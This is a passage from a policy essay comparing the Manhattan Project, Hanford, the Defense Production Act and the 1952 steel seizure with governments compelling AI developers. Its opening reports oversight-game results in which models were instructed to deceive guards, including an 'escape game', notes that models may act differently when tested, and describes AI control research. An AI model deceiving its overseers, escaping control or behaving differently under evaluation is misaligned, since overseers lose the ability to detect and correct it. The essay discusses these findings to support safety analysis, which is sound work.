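where H and G are the two ratings. They then estimate how well oversight would work if trusted models supervised slightly stronger ones, which would in turn supervise stronger ones still. For a target system 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, the best arrangement succeeded 10.0 percent of the time in the code game and 9.4 percent in the escape game. It did better in a debate game, at 51.7 percent, but a judge who guessed at random there would be right half the time.

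These figures describe simplified games in which researchers instructed models to deceive, and the paper doesn't offer them as the real constant. It does show how much the constant would matter if developers took the risk repeatedly. If each round of oversight has probability p of failing for good, and rounds come at intervals of τ, the time until control is as likely lost as kept is

t = τ × log(½) / log(1 − p)

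With p at 10 percent, that is between six and seven rounds. With Buck's three in a million, it is about 231,000.

Nobody can say which of those numbers is closer to the truth. Engels and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 20 percent from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible and Geoffrey Hinton considers it so high that loss of control is the default outcome. These are personal judgments, and there is no agreed calculation that could reconcile them.

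The physicists of 1942 could assess their risk better than AI developers can because they could put limits on what they did not know. They did not know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, but they could set a pessimistic figure from the size of the nucleus, and they knew how much energy a reaction could release. Even when they assumed the worst on both counts, they found that the reaction would die out. AI developers have no comparable upper limit on what a future system could do, and no scientific law that predicts which aims training will give it. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem the physicists did not face.

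One line of AI safety research, known as "AI control", does use pessimistic assumptions like those in LA-602. Researchers assume that a model is trying to defeat its safeguards, then check whether the safeguards hold anyway. Others have described how a developer could use such checks to argue that a powerful, possibly misaligned system is safe to deploy. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case of this kind.

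This difference would matter a great deal in a war. The physicists could report that the danger was negligible, and their check delayed nothing. A developer worried about loss of control might have to ask a government for months of extra testing based on a disputed probability. Trinity offers little guidance on how the government would respond, because the calculation came out favorably and nobody had to decide whether to give up the bomb because of the risk. The best evidence that anyone would have stopped is Compton's reported threshold, which became public in a magazine article fourteen years after the test.

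## DuPont at Hanford: a contractor's safety margins and the public's exposure

The plutonium in the Trinity bomb came from Hanford, in dry country in Washington State, where DuPont built and ran three nuclear reactors for the army. DuPont got a nearly empty site and most of the other protections it wanted, unlike Brunner Mond, which objected to a crowded site in 1915 and was overruled. The company's habit of building in spare capacity also saved the first Hanford reactor from failure. But the plant released radioactive iodine over its neighbors, and records of the releases became public only in 1986.

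### Why the army needed DuPont

A reactor makes plutonium by exposing uranium to neutrons, and a chemical plant then separates the plutonium from the uranium and from intensely radioactive by-products. In December 1942 the University of Chicago had just run the first reactor, at a fifth of a kilowatt. The army wanted reactors of 250,000 kilowatts each. Chemists had practiced the separation on half a milligram of plutonium. Smyth wrote in the official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, that in peacetime no engineer in his right mind would consider such a jump in a single stage.

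Some of the Chicago scientists thought they could build the plant themselves. They asked General Groves for 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen, he recalled in his memoir, excerpted in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). The construction force later reached 45,000. Groves decided that only DuPont could handle the whole job.

DuPont did not want to take on the plutonium project. It had no experience with nuclear physics, and its executives remembered the critics who had called the company a "merchant of death" for selling munitions in the First World War. DuPont first suggested that the government compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb. A committee did so, the government asked again, and DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December 1942. Groves relied on persuasion to get the company to agree. The Nuclear Museum quotes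 Crawford Greenewalt, who led DuPont's technical work on the project, as saying that once the US president wanted it, accepting was a "patriotic duty". DuPont's president told the board that the hazards might nearly destroy the company. He left papers describing the project face down on the table, and no director turned them over before voting to approve it.

### What DuPont got in return

DuPont refused any profit or patent rights. The contract legally had to include a fee, so the parties set it at one dollar, and the government paid all costs.

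The indemnity mattered more. *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), from a committee under Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organizer of wartime science, advised the president to protect contractors against any loss, including claims for deaths. It mentioned a very slight chance that an accident would destroy all life over a large area, and the likelihood of claims many years later that would be hard to disprove. In another passage of his memoir, quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves explained that no insurer could have taken on the risk, because secrecy ruled out telling enough insurers and nobody could estimate the odds or the damage. He also had in mind the women who painted watch dials with radium during the First World War and fell ill years afterward. The government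 set up a fund for smaller claims, which DuPont would control so that it would last for many years.

DuPont took charge of the engineering, though the University of Chicago supplied the research and had to agree to major technical decisions. The arrangement caused friction. The physicist Eugene Wigner, whose group had drawn up the water-cooled design DuPont adopted, complained that the company ignored his advice, and he offered to resign. Groves held hearings on a related dispute in August 1943 and largely took DuPont's side.

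The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* set out the parties' understanding of the dangers. Cooling water carried heat out of the reactor, but it also absorbed neutrons. If the flow stopped and the control rods failed, the water would start to boil within three seconds. With less water to absorb neutrons, the reaction would speed up, and the reactor could burst or burn and release a cloud of radioactive smoke. DuPont planned two sets of pumps with independent power supplies, emergency reservoirs, and safety rods that would slide in automatically within about a second and a half, though the reaction would take a few more seconds to stop. In March 1945, a Japanese balloon carrying an incendiary bomb hit a power line and cut the supply for two minutes, which triggered an emergency shutdown.

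Since no precaution could guarantee safety, the parties also relied on distance. They wanted no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the operating area and no main road or railway within 10 miles of a reactor. The reactors stood six or seven miles apart, so that an accident at one would be less likely to stop the others.

Groves had decided for himself that the army's land in Tennessee was too close to populated areas, so DuPont deserves only part of the credit for the Hanford site. But the company did insist on a more remote location for a smaller pilot reactor, which Arthur Compton wanted to build in a forest 20 miles from downtown Chicago. DuPont's managers found that 8,750 people lived within five miles of the forest site, and a physicist told them an accident could spread lethal radiation that far. They moved the reactor to Tennessee over Compton's objections and lost about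 two months of trial running.

DuPont did accept less testing than usual at Hanford. It would normally have gone from the laboratory to a small trial plant, then a pilot plant, then a first full-sized unit, learning from each. Instead, it designed the production reactors while the pilot reactor was still unfinished, and it told the government that, in its experience, the work needed more steps than the schedule allowed. It made up for some of the uncertainty with distance, backup systems and spare capacity.

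### The spare channels in the B Reactor

The B Reactor, the first of the three, was a block of graphite 36 feet high with aluminum tubes running through it from front to back. Each tube held a row of uranium slugs, with cooling water flowing around them. The original design called for about 1,500 tubes, but DuPont built 2,004.

Accounts disagree about who proposed the extra tubes. In a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, the DuPont scientist Dale Babcock says that he and George Graves, Greenewalt's deputy, warned that 1,500 tubes would probably not give full power, just as the shielding blocks were ready to ship. In an interview in the museum's collection, Graves said that DuPont's chief engineer had refused any more changes and that the idea for the extra tubes came from the Chicago side. The museum's profile of Graves says that the physicist John Wheeler urged the change, while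 Wheeler, speaking to Web of Stories, credited Graves. A letter in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits another DuPont man, Worthington, who set a margin of one third because chemical engineers normally did. The popular story that careful engineers corrected careless physicists is therefore too simple. Still, DuPont made the change and accepted the delay, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that some scientists complained the company was too cautious.

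The reactor began its chain reaction on 26 September 1944. When operators raised the power to nine megawatts, the reaction faded and then stopped. Some hours later the reactor could run again, but the reaction faded once more.

A chain reaction continues only if, on average, at least one neutron from each splitting nucleus goes on to split another. Fission also produces iodine-135, half of which decays in about 6.6 hours into xenon-135, and xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely readily. Half of the xenon in turn decays in about nine hours. If X is the amount of xenon and I the amount of iodine-135, then, leaving out the little xenon that fission makes directly,

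dX/dt = aI − bX − σφX

Here a and b are the decay rates of iodine and xenon, φ is the flow of neutrons, and σ is the target area of a xenon nucleus. A fresh reactor contains no iodine, so it starts normally. Over the next hours iodine builds up and decays into xenon, which absorbs neutrons until the reaction stops. The remaining iodine then runs out, the xenon decays, and the reactor can start again. Wheeler worked out from the timing that one nucleus must be decaying into another, and found the pair on a chart. Measurements on a reactor near Chicago confirmed his explanation within days.

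Extra fuel could solve the problem because the amount of xenon has a ceiling. At steady power the equation gives

X = aI / (b + σφ)

Raising the power produces more iodine, but it also supplies more neutrons, which destroy xenon. Beyond a certain point, more power adds little xenon, and a reactor with enough uranium can keep running despite it. Operators loaded more tubes in stages and reached 124 megawatts by the end of November, then had to install water fittings on about 400 of the spare tubes. With 2,002 tubes loaded, the reactor reached its full 250 megawatts on 4 February 1945. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, Greenewalt calls the extra capacity "the thing that saved us".

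The memorandum had warned a year earlier that by-products might "poison" the reaction, but nobody knew which by-product or how badly. Spare capacity is a good defense against a problem of unknown size, and DuPont's engineers apparently included it out of professional habit. But the 504 extra tubes protected production rather than people. Without them the reactor would have made too little plutonium, which would have set back the war effort but probably not harmed anyone in Washington State. The remote site and backup pumps are better evidence that a contractor can keep safety margins in wartime.

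### The iodine releases

Workers kept used fuel in deep water while it lost heat and radioactivity, then dissolved it in acid to extract the plutonium. Dissolving the fuel released radioactive iodine-131 through a 200-foot stack. The iodine settled on land and water, entered the food supply and collected in people's thyroid glands.

Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days. The memorandum called for two months of storage, which would leave about half a percent of the iodine in the fuel. After 30 days, about 7 percent would remain, or 13 times as much. According to the National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, the plant processed fuel after only a few days in the early years because plutonium was urgently needed. Heeb's *Iodine-131 Releases From the Hanford Site, 1944 Through 1947* (1993) describes storage of 30 days or longer, which was still short enough to leave a great deal of iodine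 in the fuel.

Heeb's study was part of the Hanford dose reconstruction, a government-funded project to estimate how much radiation the plant's neighbors had received. He used the plant's daily records to trace each batch of fuel from reactor to acid bath, and ran the calculation 100 times to allow for gaps in the records. The estimates are in curies, a unit of radioactivity equal to 37 billion decays a second.

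| Period | Iodine-131 released (curies) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| December 1944 | 2,139 | 0.3% |
| January–August 1945 | 274,249 | 40% |
| September–December 1945 | 280,840 | 41% |
| 1946 | 96,284 | 14% |
| 1947 | 31,848 | 5% |

The estimated total is about 685,000 curies of iodine-131, with a range across the 100 runs of roughly 616,000 to 775,000. Nearly 60 percent of it came after August 1945, when the fighting with Japan had stopped. The need for plutonium that summer may explain the early releases, but the plant went on processing fuel quickly after that need had passed. Monthly releases peaked at 92,066 curies in October 1945 and were down to 261 in December 1947. Longer storage accounts for much of the fall, since filters and scrubbers came later, and the plant eventually stored fuel for about six months. By then General Electric had replaced DuPont, having taken over in 1946.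 ATSDR's *More About the Hanford I-131 Releases* reports that the estimate for the whole project was 740,000 curies, so the first three years produced more than nine-tenths of it.

DuPont's Greenewalt studied the local weather before he placed the reactors, because he feared that still air could trap radioactive gas over the town of Pasco. But the army had acquired the land without telling residents or the state government what it was for, and most of the plant's own workers did not know what they were making. Documents on the releases became public in 1986, some four decades after the worst releases, according to the National Academies' *Hanford Site History*. Researchers first estimated the releases at 406,000 curies, then raised the figure by more than two-thirds after they discovered plant records in storage.

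The project then estimated doses for representative people across 75,000 square miles of Washington, Oregon and Idaho, according to *Project Overview*. The release figures alone are not enough to determine how many people became ill.

### Why DuPont could keep its margins

Groves could not replace DuPont at Hanford without losing months he could not spare, although Wigner and others wanted a different engineering company and a review committee proposed one for some later reactors. DuPont also had little to lose by refusing, because it had plenty of other war work and expected no profit from this job.

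DuPont's caution mostly served the army's purpose too, because a reactor that exploded or was shut down by its own by-products would make no plutonium. The memorandum lists speed, assurance of production and safe operation as the main objectives, with cost secondary, so DuPont could justify a spare pump or an extra tube as a way of getting the bomb. Nobody could justify storing the irradiated fuel longer on those grounds, because each additional week delayed the plutonium and the iodine did no visible harm to the plant.

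Timing also helped, because DuPont settled the indemnity before committing itself and the parties planned the site before anyone had built on it. Brunner Mond, by contrast, already had a factory that officials wanted to use at once. Once Hanford was running, DuPont had much less to bargain with, and the decision about how long to store fuel came up every time a reactor discharged a load.

AI developers only partly share these advantages. Few companies can train the most capable models, but a government still has more than one to choose from. OpenAI agreed to supply classified military networks in the same month that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. A developer would have more leverage if its model were well ahead of the others or if the government needed its staff to build the next one. Refusing would also be harder for an AI developer than it was for DuPont, because AI is its main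 business.

Whether caution serves the mission depends on the safeguard. Tests for loss of control of an AI model are more like longer fuel storage than spare tubes, because they delay delivery. A developer has already built and sold its current models, but it can still negotiate over those it has not trained.

### What indemnity does to care

Indemnity brought a careful company into a dangerous project, and it also removed one reason for the company to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of an accident by p, and the accident would cause damage L for which the company is liable. If the government pays a share s of that damage, a company thinking only of money will take the precaution when

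c < p(1 − s)L

With full indemnity, s is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, so no precaution is worth its cost. DuPont still took many precautions because its own employees worked beside the reactors, its reputation was at stake, and the government paid for the precautions as well as the damage. These motives were weaker for iodine, which drifted away from the plant toward people who did not know the iodine was there.

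The government's secrecy also protected it from claims, because people who did not know about the releases could not ask for compensation. Secrecy therefore weakened the incentive to be careful that came with taking over the liability. The arrangement outlasted the war. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont agreed to build the hydrogen bomb plant for another dollar and on the same terms. A government that wanted an AI developer to deploy a model before finishing its tests could make a similar offer, separate from the immunity that the Defense Production Act gives companies for obeying orders issued under it. The developer would then have less to lose from an accident, and outsiders could not hold either party to account unless they learned which tests the developer had skipped.

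## The Korean War: the Defense Production Act and the steel seizure

General Groves had to persuade DuPont to build the Hanford reactors. Today, a president could instead order an AI developer to do comparable work under the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. But a president's power over private companies has limits, even in wartime. In April 1952, while American and Chinese troops were fighting in Korea, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without relying on the DPA or any other statute, and the Supreme Court made him give them back.

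### Priorities, compelled acceptance and allocation

The Act's strongest powers are in Title I. Its main section, the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require companies to perform defense contracts before any others. To secure that priority, he can make any company he finds capable of the work accept such a contract. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent he considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

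The section excludes employment contracts, so although a president could order a developer to build something, he could not use Title I to stop the engineers who knew how to build it from resigning. This exclusion may matter more for AI than it did for steel or aluminum.

The findings the president must make are undemanding. To give a contract priority, he must find that it is necessary or appropriate to promote national defense. To compel a company to accept the contract, he must also find that the company can do the work. Allocation requires only the national defense finding. Controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market requires a stricter test. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without disrupting that market enough to cause appreciable hardship. Congress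 withdrew most of the power over civilian markets in June 1953, a month before the armistice, but left this exception.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the stricter test as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute applies it only to civilian distribution, so an order for one company's model for military use would not have to meet it. None of the findings concerns whether the product is safe.

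The Act also defines "national defense" broadly, to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In October 2026, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026), the Trump administration put $42 million of DPA money into a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, citing an earlier finding that gas capacity was critical to defense operations. That money came under Title III, which covers subsidies rather than orders, but the same definition applies to both. A president at war with China could apply it to a frontier AI model without straining its meaning.

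Under Commerce Department regulations, a rated order carries a delivery date, a signature, and a priority rating of either DO or the higher DX, both of which outrank unrated work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) gives the company 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. An agency preparing for an imminent hazard can shorten the deadline to 12 hours, or to six hours once the hazard has occurred. The company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or attach different terms.

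Most rated orders are routine. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* cites a count of more than 2.5 million rated contracts and orders between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, according to research by James Baker, a former military appeals judge, that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) cites in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. Courts have therefore said little about how far that power reaches.

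Willfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be trivial for a large developer, but the prison term might worry its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defied it would risk penalties for contempt.

Title VII lets the president obtain whatever information he considers necessary to administer or enforce the Act. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make AI companies report on their training runs, their protection of model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The government has since rescinded the order, but the power remains. A wartime government could use it to find out which dangerous capabilities a developer had discovered but not disclosed, so the Act could support safeguards as well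 as override them.

### Section 707: protection for those who obey

DuPont had to negotiate its indemnity, but a company that obeys a DPA order automatically gets a different kind of protection. Under section 707 of the Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for anything that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later decides that the order was invalid.

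According to Haynes Boone, this section ordinarily protects a supplier that fills a rated order first from breach-of-contract claims by the customers it delays. The wording covers much more than late deliveries. If the government ordered a developer to deliver a model before testing it, and the model then hurt people, the developer could argue that it owed them nothing. It might make the same argument against a state whose AI law it had broken by complying with the order.

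The section also makes refusing an order riskier than obeying it, because a company is protected if it complies with an unlawful order but faces prosecution if it refuses a lawful one. A cautious lawyer who thought an order was probably invalid could still advise the company to comply and dispute it afterward.

The protection does not require the government to reimburse a company that settles a lawsuit, as litigation over Agent Orange established. In the 1960s the government ordered this herbicide from several chemical companies under the DPA, to its own specifications, for use in Vietnam. Veterans later sued the companies over illnesses they blamed on it, and in 1984 the companies settled for $180 million. Two of them asked the government to reimburse them, arguing that section 707 implied a promise to do so. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the section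 provides immunity, which a company can use as a defense in court, but not indemnity.

Section 707 therefore gives a company less than DuPont's contract did, because the government had agreed to cover DuPont's losses. It could also leave injured people worse off than the Silvertown victims' families, who received a little money from the British government. Section 707 can defeat injured people's claims against the company without creating a fund to compensate them.

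### Expiry and renewal

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but it missed the deadline of 30 September 2025 amid disagreement over the Act's scope. Agencies could not award new rated contracts during the lapse, but existing ones stayed in force, and agencies could arguably place new orders under them, according to Haynes Boone. Suppliers kept their protection under Section 707, which does not expire.

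The lapse lasted six weeks. On 12 November 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, 2025), President Trump signed a funding law that revived the Act until 30 January 2026. The annual defense policy law then extended it to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap funding law extended it again to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the stopgap law 90–6 and the House passed it 370–48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The president signed it on 2 September.

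In early December 2026 the Act is therefore still in force, but it is due to expire within days. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported on 30 November that Congress had not yet replaced the stopgap and that a senator on the Appropriations Committee expected another one, running into February or March. The current stopgap extended the DPA, and the next one may too.

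Expiry dates would probably not restrain a president for long in a major war. The Defense Production Act (DPA) lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the entire American-led air and ground campaign against Iraq. In January 1991 President George H.W. Bush issued an order that let agencies give defense work priority under other statutes, including the selective service law. When Congress renewed the DPA, it made the renewal retroactive to 20 October 1990.

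A bill before Congress, H.R. 7688, would renew the Act until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August. According to the Congressional Research Service's overview, the bill would also limit presidents' use of Title I to addressing a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This might stop some peacetime uses but would do little in a war, because the president declares national emergencies himself.

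The text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) includes a firmer limit, under which a president could control the civilian distribution of a material for no more than a year, plus up to 180 days if he personally reported to Congress that national defense required it. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information under Title VII from $10,000 to $100,000 and set up a subcommittee to study how AI and other new technologies affect national defense.

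Another provision would let the president "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies or critical minerals. The present Act gives the president no such power. The Congressional Research Service points out that the bill does not define "relevant". The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly of mining and processing. But if AI counted as a critical technology, a president could try to use the provision to lift a federal testing rule.

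### Three demands on an AI developer

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis the day after Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic in February 2026. He argues that what the law allows depends on what the government asks for. The outcome depends mostly on whether the Act can force a company to supply something it does not already make, and whether the government wants an existing product or a new one.

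The government would have the strongest case if it ordered a developer only to give it priority over other customers for an existing model. Rozenshtein calls this power well established, and agencies already use it to buy software. Such an order would leave the model's usage restrictions and safeguards unchanged.

The Defense Production Act could still reduce safety testing. Developers test new models on the same kinds of chips that they use to serve customers, and the regulations require suppliers to schedule their operations to meet the delivery dates on rated orders. A company's own tests have no priority rating, and nothing in the regulations protects time for them. In a war with heavy military demand for AI, a developer might have too little computing power left to test its next model properly, even if no official had asked it to skip any tests.

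If the government demanded the same model without usage restrictions, it could say that the weights and capabilities would be unchanged and only the contract would differ. The developer could reply that its restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted version.

Section 700.13 of the regulations helps the developer somewhat by letting a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But the exception applies only if the supplier treats its customers alike, so a developer that had already dropped its restrictions for one agency would struggle to rely on it. The Commerce Department can also direct that the exception does not apply. The government could instead use the allocation power, which lets the president set conditions. Rozenshtein quotes Charlie Bullock, who has also analyzed the DPA's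 application to AI, as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk". He thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

If the government ordered a developer to train the refusals out of its model, the result would look much more like a new product. Some agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security, believe the Act can make companies accept orders for things they do not ordinarily make. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. Section 700.13 partly supports him, because by default it lets a supplier reject an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed".

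The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly if it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine to strike down most of President Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine would be less useful against the DPA, because Congress plainly meant the Act to allow some compulsion. The government could also argue that retraining falls under the Act's definition of services, which includes developing a "critical technology item".

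In the nearest precedent, the FBI asked courts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock suspects' iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused in one of these cases because he concluded that Congress had chosen not to give the government that power. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which helps courts carry out powers they already have and does not authorize anyone to commandeer production. The DPA does grant a power to compel, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did. Rozenshtein still thinks judges might hesitate to make a company build something fundamentally at odds with its own product.

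A developer might also argue that forced retraining violates its freedom of speech. If its choices about how a model behaves are like an editor's choices, an order to remove a refusal would make the company express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices doubted how far the principle goes. The argument seems stronger for a refusal that reflects a moral position, such as declining to help with mass surveillance, than for a safeguard that blocks instructions for making nerve agents. A court could easily treat that safeguard as a safety device on a product, so the company's most important safeguards would have a weaker claim to protection as speech.

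### Delivery before the safety tests are done

Rozenshtein does not discuss an order to hand over a new model before its developer has finished testing it. His reasoning extends to that case, but no court has ruled on anything like it, so what follows is more speculative.

Such an order would fall somewhere between the last two demands. The developer would not have to build anything, because the weights exist as soon as training ends, but it would never have sold the model. It could refuse the order by calling the model "an item not supplied", or by using another exception in section 700.13, for items that a supplier makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A model that only the company's staff had used would seem to qualify. A preview for a few customers could weaken this defense, because a supplier that has sold some of an item must accept rated orders up to the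 amount it sold.

The outcome might depend on whether a court defined the item as one particular model, which the developer has never supplied, or as access to the company's most capable model, which the developer supplies every day. Under the second definition, the government is only asking for the latest version.

A developer could also base a defense on the delivery date. The regulations forbid a supplier to accept a rated order that it cannot fill on time, and require it to offer the earliest date it can meet. The developer could argue that the model will not be ready until its safety tests are complete. The government would reply that the model already works and that the tests are the company's own choice. An aircraft maker could easily persuade a judge that flight tests are part of making an aircraft, but an AI developer would have to show that its tests are a normal part of production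 too. A published safety framework would be useful evidence if the developer had followed it consistently, but much less useful if the developer had rewritten it whenever competitors pulled ahead.

The other arguments mostly favor the government. A delivery date is a normal part of a rated order, so requiring an early one looks less like a vast new power than forcing a company to retrain its model does. The free-speech claim is also weaker, because the company would not have to change what the model says. Of the three demands, a developer would probably have the strongest case against retraining, a weaker one against early delivery, and the weakest against the loss of its usage restrictions.

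The Act does seem to limit who a company could be forced to give the model to. Title I deals with contracts, orders and the allocation of resources, so it gives the president no obvious way to make a company release a model to the public. Delivering it only to the armed forces would reduce the risk that members of the public used it to make weapons. It would do little to prevent loss of control, and the extra copy would give an enemy another place to steal the weights from.

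The government may not need to win any of these arguments. Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. He also quotes Baker's observation that the possibility of using such a power can be enough to get a result, as it may have been at Silvertown.

### The steel seizure

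At the end of 1951 the steelworkers' union was ready to strike for higher pay, but it held off at Truman's request while a federal board studied the dispute. The board recommended a raise. The steel companies refused to pay it unless the government let them increase their prices by more than its wartime controls allowed. The union then called a national strike for 9 April 1952.

A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered the secretary of commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of the mills and keep them running. Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, swore that a stoppage would immediately endanger the war effort. Very little changed inside the mills, because Sawyer told the companies' presidents to go on managing them for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and said he would accept whatever it decided, but Congress took no action.

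Truman had lawful alternatives. Under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 he could have asked a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but the union had already waited longer than that, and he disliked the law, which Congress had passed over his veto. Title II of the DPA at that time also let the government requisition property and condemn land through the courts. Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court that this procedure was too cumbersome and slow for the crisis.

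On 2 June 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, held that a president's power to order the seizure of the steel mills must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes when it wrote the Taft–Hartley Act. Black also held that Truman's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take private property to stop a strike at home, which Black considered a job for lawmakers rather than military authorities.

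Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by two other justices. He argued that Congress had passed laws approving the war effort and a huge program of military production, and that the president was carrying out those laws by keeping the steel mills running. A wartime president could make the same argument about AI if Congress had funded a military program that depended on one company's model.

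Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become more influential than Black's. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, because it combines his own constitutional authority with everything that Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own authority, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory.
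3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress. His power is then at its "lowest ebb", because he has only his own authority minus whatever authority Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had provided other procedures and Truman had ignored them. The government returned the mills, and the union went on a strike that lasted 53 days while the fighting in Korea continued.

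The case is unusually good evidence that courts can restrain a president in wartime. Truman or Roosevelt, both Democrats, had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's appointees voted against him. Korea was also closer to a great-power war than any American conflict since, because Chinese and American armies fought for more than two years. But the fighting stayed on the peninsula, and the war was unpopular at home. William Rehnquist, who was Jackson's law clerk at the time and later became chief justice, believed public opinion had turned against the government during the dispute and had influenced the Court.

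The Court had been more deferential in the Second World War. In 1944 it upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, also by six votes to three and in an opinion by Black. In that case Congress had backed the president by making it a crime to disobey the military's orders.

### Seizures that Congress allowed

Roosevelt's government took over dozens of plants, mines and other businesses during the Second World War. Some of the early seizures had no clear basis in statute. In June 1941, before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt sent troops to a strikebound aircraft factory in California. Jackson, then his attorney general, defended the action. Eleven years later, Jackson wrote that he did not regard the seizure as a precedent, and that a judge should not be bound by what he had argued as an advocate.

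Most of the later seizures rested on statutes. The draft law of 1940 let the president place compulsory orders with manufacturers and take over the plants of those that refused. In June 1943 Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act authorized him to seize plants, mines and facilities where labor disputes threatened war production, and required the government to return each one within 60 days after production recovered. The episode shows that a legislature can press a wartime president to accept more power than he has asked for, though Roosevelt objected mainly to other parts of the law.

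The best-known target was Montgomery Ward, a retail and mail-order company whose chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to obey federal orders about its union. Soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office in April 1944. After a second seizure that December, a district judge ruled that the 1943 act covered producers but not shops. The government kept control while it appealed, and an appeals court reversed the ruling. The army returned the business before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

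These seizures were meant to keep goods moving, usually by ending a dispute over pay or union rights, so they are weak evidence about whether a government would seize a company that wanted to delay a product for safety reasons. But low output alone could also lead to a seizure. In April 1942 the navy took over Brewster Aeronautical, an aircraft maker, because it was delivering too few planes. A wartime government might view an AI developer that withheld its best model similarly.

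After the war, Congress put a version of the power to seize plants into the Selective Service Act of 1948, and that provision remains law. The president can order articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the armed forces, and he can take immediate possession of the plant, mine or other facility of a company that refuses or fails to supply them. The government must pay fair compensation. A person who willfully disobeys faces up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, a harsher penalty than the DPA's. An older law on industrial mobilization gives the president a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent. Congress let the DPA's own requisition power expire in 1953.

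Nobody has tested whether an AI model counts as an "article" or a data center as a "facility" under the 1948 law. If they do, seizure could be more effective against an AI developer than it was against a factory, because a trained model keeps working after the people who built it resign, while a steel mill produces nothing without steelworkers. The government would need the model's builders mainly to build the next model or to recognize when something had gone wrong with the current one.

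### Why Youngstown would protect an AI developer less

Truman lost because he acted without Congress. A president who issued a DPA order would claim to be acting with Congress's authorization, and so to fall within Jackson's first category. Jackson wrote that a seizure under an act of Congress would enjoy "the widest latitude of judicial interpretation", and that anyone who challenged it would bear a heavy burden. The dispute would then be about what the DPA means rather than about the president's powers.

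*Youngstown* would hardly help a developer resist a demand for priority access, which the Act clearly authorizes, but it could help considerably against forced retraining. If a court found that Title I does not authorize forced retraining, the president would lose the statute's support, and he might fall into the third category if the court concluded that Congress had deliberately limited the power. The same could happen if he issued a new order while the DPA had lapsed, or if he seized a laboratory without meeting the conditions of the selective service law.

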